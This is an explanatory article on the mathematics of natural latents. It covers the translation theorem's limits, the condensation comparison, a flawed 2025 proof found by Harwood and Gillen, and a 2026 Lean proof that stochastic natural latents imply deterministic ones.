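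The gap can be made arbitrarily large. With an N-bit channel and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N × 2⁻ᴹ bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If N = 2^(M/2), the errors shrink towards zero as M grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially in the divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

The counterexample doesn't contradict the translation theorem, because Bob's constant isn't a mediator under Alice's distribution, since it leaves nearly a million bits of correlation unexplained.

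Readers of the post questioned whether the result was a defect. One pointed out that a short paper describing a decisive experiment can rightly overturn a researcher's picture of the brain, so a small update should sometimes change the concepts a lot. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis about the channel instead of blending them into one. The figure of 50 bits also understates how much Alice and Bob disagree, because when shown the input, Alice is nearly certain of the output and Bob has almost no idea. If the channel always behaves the same way, they would agree after watching a single transmission. The example therefore seems more worrying for agents with little shared evidence than for agents who have watched the same channel for years, but it still rules out the general guarantee Wentworth and Lorell wanted.

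### Attempts at a repair

Wentworth and Lorell considered using another measure of closeness, since distributions with a divergence of 50 bits can be very different. They were reluctant to give up Kullback–Leibler divergence because they hope to connect the theory to thermodynamics. They also considered assuming one true distribution for the environment and requiring both agents' latents to be natural over that distribution.

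A third repair uses the latent obtained by redrawing every observable given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's redrawn latents still differ by about a million bits of information about the data. But Alice and Bob agree, to within about 100 bits on average, about what any particular value of the latent implies for the data. In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that a bound of this kind holds in general. The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, and they called it mediocre.

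According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, if a latent stays approximately natural when the weights in a mixture of distributions change, then it is approximately natural over each of those distributions separately. The post's example is a weighted average of stock-price models. If one of the models is an intern's random number generator, a latent for "market conditions" won't stay approximately natural when that model gets more weight. A modeller can test a latent by changing the weights, but neither latent in the channel example would pass.

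*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* uses no probability distributions. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that favours the shortest programs that reproduce its data. In its story, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink, and the bartender understands which kind the customer wants.

Here the observables are strings of data, one per drink, and program length replaces entropy. For mediation, Λ plus a separate string of details for each drink must be nearly the shortest description of all the drinks together. For redundancy, Λ′ plus the details of any one drink must be nearly the shortest description of that drink alone. By the same argument about the pipe, a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. Natural latents are again the smallest mediators and the largest redunds, and any two of them determine each other up to small terms. This suggests that the core result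 doesn't depend on the details of probability theory.

Wentworth has cited this version as a way around the tiny-mixtures problem. It avoids the problem by assuming that the agents have exactly the same data points and use the same Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, so it does not cover agents with slightly different data. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. The version also assumes that the customer and the bartender have already divided the room into individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification".

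### Outside assessments

The most detailed outside criticism is older than the 2025 theorem. In a 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner examined the telephone theorem, the repeated-resampling definition of redundancy and an early form of the argument about smallest mediators. They saw significant conceptual progress, but weren't convinced by the claim that the core theory was 80% nailed down.

One of their objections was that the theorems applied only in infinite limits. The rotation speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before it could reach another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance is of little use for gears. Wentworth agreed. The finite error bounds he and Lorell have since proved largely answer this objection, at least for agents with the same predictions. The reviewers' points about scrambled representations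 and the choice of variables apply as much to the 2025 theorem as to the earlier ones.

The reviewers also found it worrying that almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, no major empirical test had appeared. The 2025 paper doesn't include one, and its only numerical example is the pair of coin medians.

Outside work from 2026 examines how well any latent can satisfy the approximate conditions. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* concludes that two observers with different views of the same world never hold exactly the same concept. An AI's version of a shared concept would include something a human couldn't recover from human observations alone, and vice versa. The post's exact results are for jointly Gaussian observables and use the stochastic version of redundancy, so they don't directly measure the error in the 2025 translation theorem.

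## When the condition fails, and the gap between its two versions

The translation theorem is useful only if a natural latent exists for the data, and often none does. For two observables, Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given some quantity that each of them alone determines. You can check this by hand for small examples.

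### When an exact natural latent exists

Drawing a line between each value of X₁ and every value of X₂ that can occur with it joins the values into clusters. An exact redund has the same value at both ends of every line, so it must be constant across each cluster. The cluster label is therefore the largest exact redund, which information theorists call the Gács–Körner common part. The label is also an exact natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent within every cluster, and otherwise no exact natural latent exists.

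The toy case with two blocks meets the condition, because its clusters are the low and high blocks and X and Y are independent within each. Now suppose that X and Y must also be within 1 of each other, with all the remaining pairs equally likely. The lines still connect all the low values, so the block label is still the largest exact redund. But given "low", learning that X is 1 rules out 3, 4 and 5 for Y. X and Y share 0.89 bits that the label doesn't explain, so no exact natural latent exists.

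If every pair of values is possible, as in the leaky version of the toy case, there is only one cluster and the only exact redunds are constants. Allowing the latent to be random doesn't help, because the exact stochastic version requires the distribution of Λ given x₁ to equal its distribution given x₂ whenever x₁ and x₂ can occur together. With only one cluster, the distribution is the same everywhere, so the latent carries no information about the data.

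The simplest case where the condition fails is two flips of a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, two heads and two tails each have probability 1/3, and the two mixed results each have probability 1/6. All four results can occur, so only a constant is an exact redund. Allowing approximation doesn't produce a useful latent either. Using the first flip as the latent gives perfect mediation, but the second flip leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant has a mediation error of only 0.08 bits, but that is all the information the flips share, so the constant captures none of it. Some latent always passes if ε is large enough, so "no natural latent exists" has to mean that no latent has errors well below the amount of shared information.

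### Information that only some observables share

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's December 2023 post raised a different kind of failure, using the example of three boxes of donuts. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small donuts, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate.

Suppose that each observable is a sample from one box, large enough to determine that box's size and flavour ratios, and that each ratio is equally likely to be high or low. Box 3's flavour ratio is independent of the one that boxes 1 and 2 share. If the latent is the size ratio, it can be determined from any box, but boxes 1 and 2 still share 1 bit about flavour, so the mediation error is 1 bit. Adding their flavour ratio to the latent removes that error, but box 3 provides no information about that ratio, so the redundancy error becomes 1 bit. No latent over all three boxes satisfies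 both conditions exactly.

Another reader suggested splitting each observable in two, which gives a natural latent over the sizes alone. But the same reader pointed out that nearly everything in the world is slightly correlated with everything else, so someone who can split observables at will could find a "shared concept" for a collection of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms and philosophy papers.

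Sam Eisenstat's condensation theory, the subject of Demski's *Condensation*, handles the donuts without splitting the observables. It allows a separate latent for every subset of them. The size ratio belongs to all three boxes, one flavour ratio to boxes 1 and 2, and the other to box 3 alone. To score a model on a subset of the observables, you add up the entropy of every latent that contributes to any observable in the subset, counting only what each latent adds to those above it. This total can't be lower than the entropy of the subset, and a good model comes close to that minimum for every subset at once. If a modeller attached the first flavour ratio to all three boxes, the total for box 3 would be 1 bit too high.

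The score covers every subset of the data because a model can do well on the full dataset but badly on part of it. For example, a model that predicts each data point from all the earlier ones can describe the full dataset with no waste, but it does badly on the last point alone, because it needs all the earlier points to predict that one. If the points fall into clusters, a model with latents for the cluster centres does much better.

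In condensation, a perfect score on every subset requires each observable to determine every latent that contributes to it. This is strong redundancy, except that each latent has to be redundant only over its own subset.

A comparison of the two theories from March 2026 proves several links between them:

- Given an approximate condensation, collect every latent that contributes to more than one observable. Together they form an approximate natural latent under the weak version of redundancy. For the donuts, this is the size ratio plus the flavour ratio of boxes 1 and 2. It passes the weak test because leaving out any one box still leaves box 1 or box 2.
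- The result is also strongly redundant over a set of observables if smaller groups within the set share almost nothing extra. Boxes 1 and 2 by themselves meet this requirement, but the three boxes together don't.
- In the other direction, any strongly redundant natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error.

The comparison also derives the agreement between two exact natural latents as a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. Under the general theorem, two perfect condensations must match in each latent taken together with all the latents above it, so an individual latent may still differ. Condensation therefore covers more data but gives a looser guarantee about any single latent.

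### The case for the deterministic version

A natural latent may satisfy only the stochastic version of redundancy. An example in the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, August 2025; "∃" means "there exists") uses a bathroom where the temperature affects both the mirror and your skin. Once you know whether the mirror is foggy, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking for goose pimples, and vice versa, but you still don't know the temperature. The example works only if the mirror fogs over at roughly the temperatures that give you goose pimples.

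Wentworth and Lorell would prefer to work with deterministic latents because the guarantees are simpler. If Alice's latent is deterministic, it is approximately a function of Bob's. For stochastic latents, the corresponding theorem in their 2024 paper needed random functions and an assumption that Alice's and Bob's latents are related only through the observables. It also wasn't clear whose model the joint distribution of the two latents belonged to. They later called that paper mediocre, mainly for this reason.

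The deterministic version is less general, because people are usually still uncertain about a hidden variable after seeing all the data. This would matter little if every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic one nearly as good. In the bathroom example, the deterministic latent might be whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs over. Exact natural latents always have such a counterpart, since the cluster label is deterministic.

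If two observables have an exact stochastic natural latent, they also have an exact deterministic one. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that this also holds approximately, so that a stochastic natural latent with error ε implies a deterministic one with error of about ε. A bound of two or three times ε would be enough, but it had to hold for large errors as well as tiny ones.

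Dropping the last digits of the latent, as with the bias of a coin, doesn't always work. One reader proposed a test case that amounts to two witnesses reporting the result of a fair coin flip, each wrong 10% of the time. With probability 0.44 the second witness gives the same report as the first, and otherwise their mistakes are independent. The latent is the coin flip, which is a single bit and so has no digits to drop.

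| Latent | Version | Mediation error | Two redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin flip | Stochastic | 0.089 bits | 0.091 and 0.091 bits | 0.271 bits |
| The coin flip | Deterministic | 0.089 bits | 0.469 and 0.469 bits | 1.027 bits |
| The first report | Deterministic | 0 bits | 0 and 0.472 bits | 0.472 bits |
| A constant | Deterministic | 0.528 bits | 0 and 0 bits | 0.528 bits |

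No deterministic latent has a lower total error here than a copy of one report, so moving to the deterministic version multiplies it by about 1.74.

### The August 2025 proof and its flaw

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025 and closed their bounty. They first redrew the latent from its distribution given X₂ alone, which in the bathroom means picking a plausible temperature from the state of the mirror. Goose pimples add no information about this temperature beyond what the mirror gives, so one redundancy error drops to zero. They then looked for a latent where no error could be reduced without increasing another, and merged any of its values that implied the same distribution over an observable. The resulting latent was a function of the data.

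The first stage relied on a theorem from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). The theorem bounded the remaining redundancy error of the redrawn latent by 9ε when both redundancy errors of the original latent were at most ε.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof came out just before they started, so they decided to study it and look for a better bound. After about 20 hours, they found a fatal flaw in the proof, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

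The flaw was in the theorem about redrawing. Its proof first shrank all the errors by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time. For tiny errors, it then treated the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a squared distance, so that ordinary geometry applied. Three steps of length √ε cover a distance of at most 3√ε, so the squared distance is at most 9ε.

But the divergence behaves like a squared distance only when the two distributions give nearly equal probabilities to each outcome. Adding blanks multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. An outcome that is ten times as likely under one distribution as under the other remains so, however small the total error becomes.

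Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with a ratio above 10 where the theorem's bound was 9. They soon found a family of cases in which the ratio grows without limit, so raising the constant would not fix the theorem. Both pairs of researchers had seen signs of this in numerical searches but initially blamed rounding error, which was understandable because one of the test cases uses a probability of 10⁻⁹¹.

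Wentworth and Lorell checked the counterexamples and wrote that they were now more than 80% confident of "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". This was too pessimistic, because the unbounded cases disproved a claim about redundancy alone, and the conjecture also assumes that the latent mediates. Gillen spent much of the next week looking for a counterexample to the conjecture itself and found none. The best deterministic error was always within a factor of 2 of the stochastic one.

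### Partial repairs

Wentworth and Lorell's first repair was a result about applying both redundancy conditions in turn. Let P be the original distribution. Let Q be the distribution after redrawing the latent from X₁ alone, and S the distribution after redrawing it from X₂ alone. Let R be the result of redrawing it from X₁ and then redrawing that new latent from X₂. They proved, with some help from a language model, that

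D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Doing both redraws therefore costs no more than the sum of doing each separately. This doesn't restore the lost theorem, which needs a bound on D(Q‖R), the error of the redrawn latent measured from its own distribution. A pair of values that is very rare under P adds almost nothing to the errors on the right, but it may be common under Q.

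In October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the lost theorem with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each of two distributions with their average, so it is symmetric and also penalises outcomes that are rare under only one of them. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which the broken proof had needed. If the original latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and mediation error ε_med, then redrawing it from X₁ gives a latent with these errors:

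- 0 on the first redundancy condition
- at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² on the second
- at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)² on mediation

When the three original errors are equal, both bounds come to 9ε, the figure in the failed theorem. But Jensen–Shannon errors are not entropies and can't exceed 1 bit however much information is missing, so they can't be substituted into the translation theorem. The redrawn latent may also still be random. Lorell wasn't sure whether to move the rest of the theory to the new measure.

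Harwood and Gillen went back to the original errors. They pointed out that two deterministic latents are always available, a constant and a copy of one observable. The better of the two has a largest error of at most

min[I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂), H(X₂ | X₁)].

In the family of distributions they tested, the best deterministic latent did hardly any better than this. The numerical optimiser returned a copy when the observables were strongly correlated and a constant when they weren't. To prove the conjecture this way, they needed to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than this minimum, which they hadn't managed to do.

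### A proof in 2026

In August 2026, Lorell settled the April 2025 conjecture. *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presents a proof that he produced in about a month of work with frontier language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that

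I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)].

The left-hand side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the bracket is the total stochastic error of Λ. The constant C is the same for all distributions, and Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. A reader who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture confirmed that the proof covers that statement too.

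Other contributors have since reduced C to 698 and then to 96. C can't be lower than 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be between about 2 and 5. Another Lean proof extends the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. It covers weak redundancy, strong redundancy and everything in between.

The constant's present size limits the theorem's usefulness. A constant latent always has a total error of I(X₁; X₂), so the theorem provides new information only if the observables share more than C times the stochastic error. For the two blocks of noisy measurements used earlier, the total stochastic error approaches 1 bit as the blocks grow. With C = 96, the blocks would have to share about 96 bits, which would take roughly 2¹⁹¹ measurements in each, whereas with C = 2, 12 measurements in each would be enough. Lorell would also like a proof that is constructive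 and that people can follow. He decided against writing out the current one in prose.

The theorem bounds the total error, and a natural stronger statement is false. One contributor wanted a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has a redundancy error at most a fixed multiple of the original. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, found a counterexample. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. It mediates slightly better than a constant, with a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates better than a constant has a total redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about 100 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of revealing X₁ shrinks. However, if the mediation error is allowed to rise by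 0.006 bits, a constant latent meets both requirements.

### What the failed proof affected

The September 2025 paper came out after Wentworth and Lorell announced the first proof and before anyone found the flaw. Its theorems don't depend on that proof, because they assume the deterministic version and their proofs never redraw a latent from one observable.

The flaw did undermine the reason for using only the deterministic version. Wentworth and Lorell had opened the paper by saying they could now use that version alone without losing generality, but they later added a note withdrawing this claim. The 2026 theorem restores the claim up to the constant C. If Alice has a good enough stochastic natural latent, a deterministic one exists, and the translation theorem applies to that one but still doesn't guarantee that her original latent is a function of Bob's.

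### Does a largest redund always exist?

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a second bounty, of $500 plus another $500, for a related question. They asked whether there is always an approximately deterministic redund that contains nearly everything in every other approximate redund, even when the data have no natural latent. A positive answer would also have proved the April conjecture, because a stochastic natural latent is itself a redund. The largest redund would therefore contain nearly all of that latent's information about the data and mediate nearly as well.

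Exact redunds can all be combined into one, and the result is the cluster label. Approximate redunds are harder to combine because their errors can add up. If a hundred latents each have a redundancy error of ε, the combination may have an error of 100ε.

Lorell's 2026 proof doesn't answer this question, because the May conjecture implies the April one but not vice versa. The May question still seems open, and a reader asked about progress on redunds after the proof appeared.
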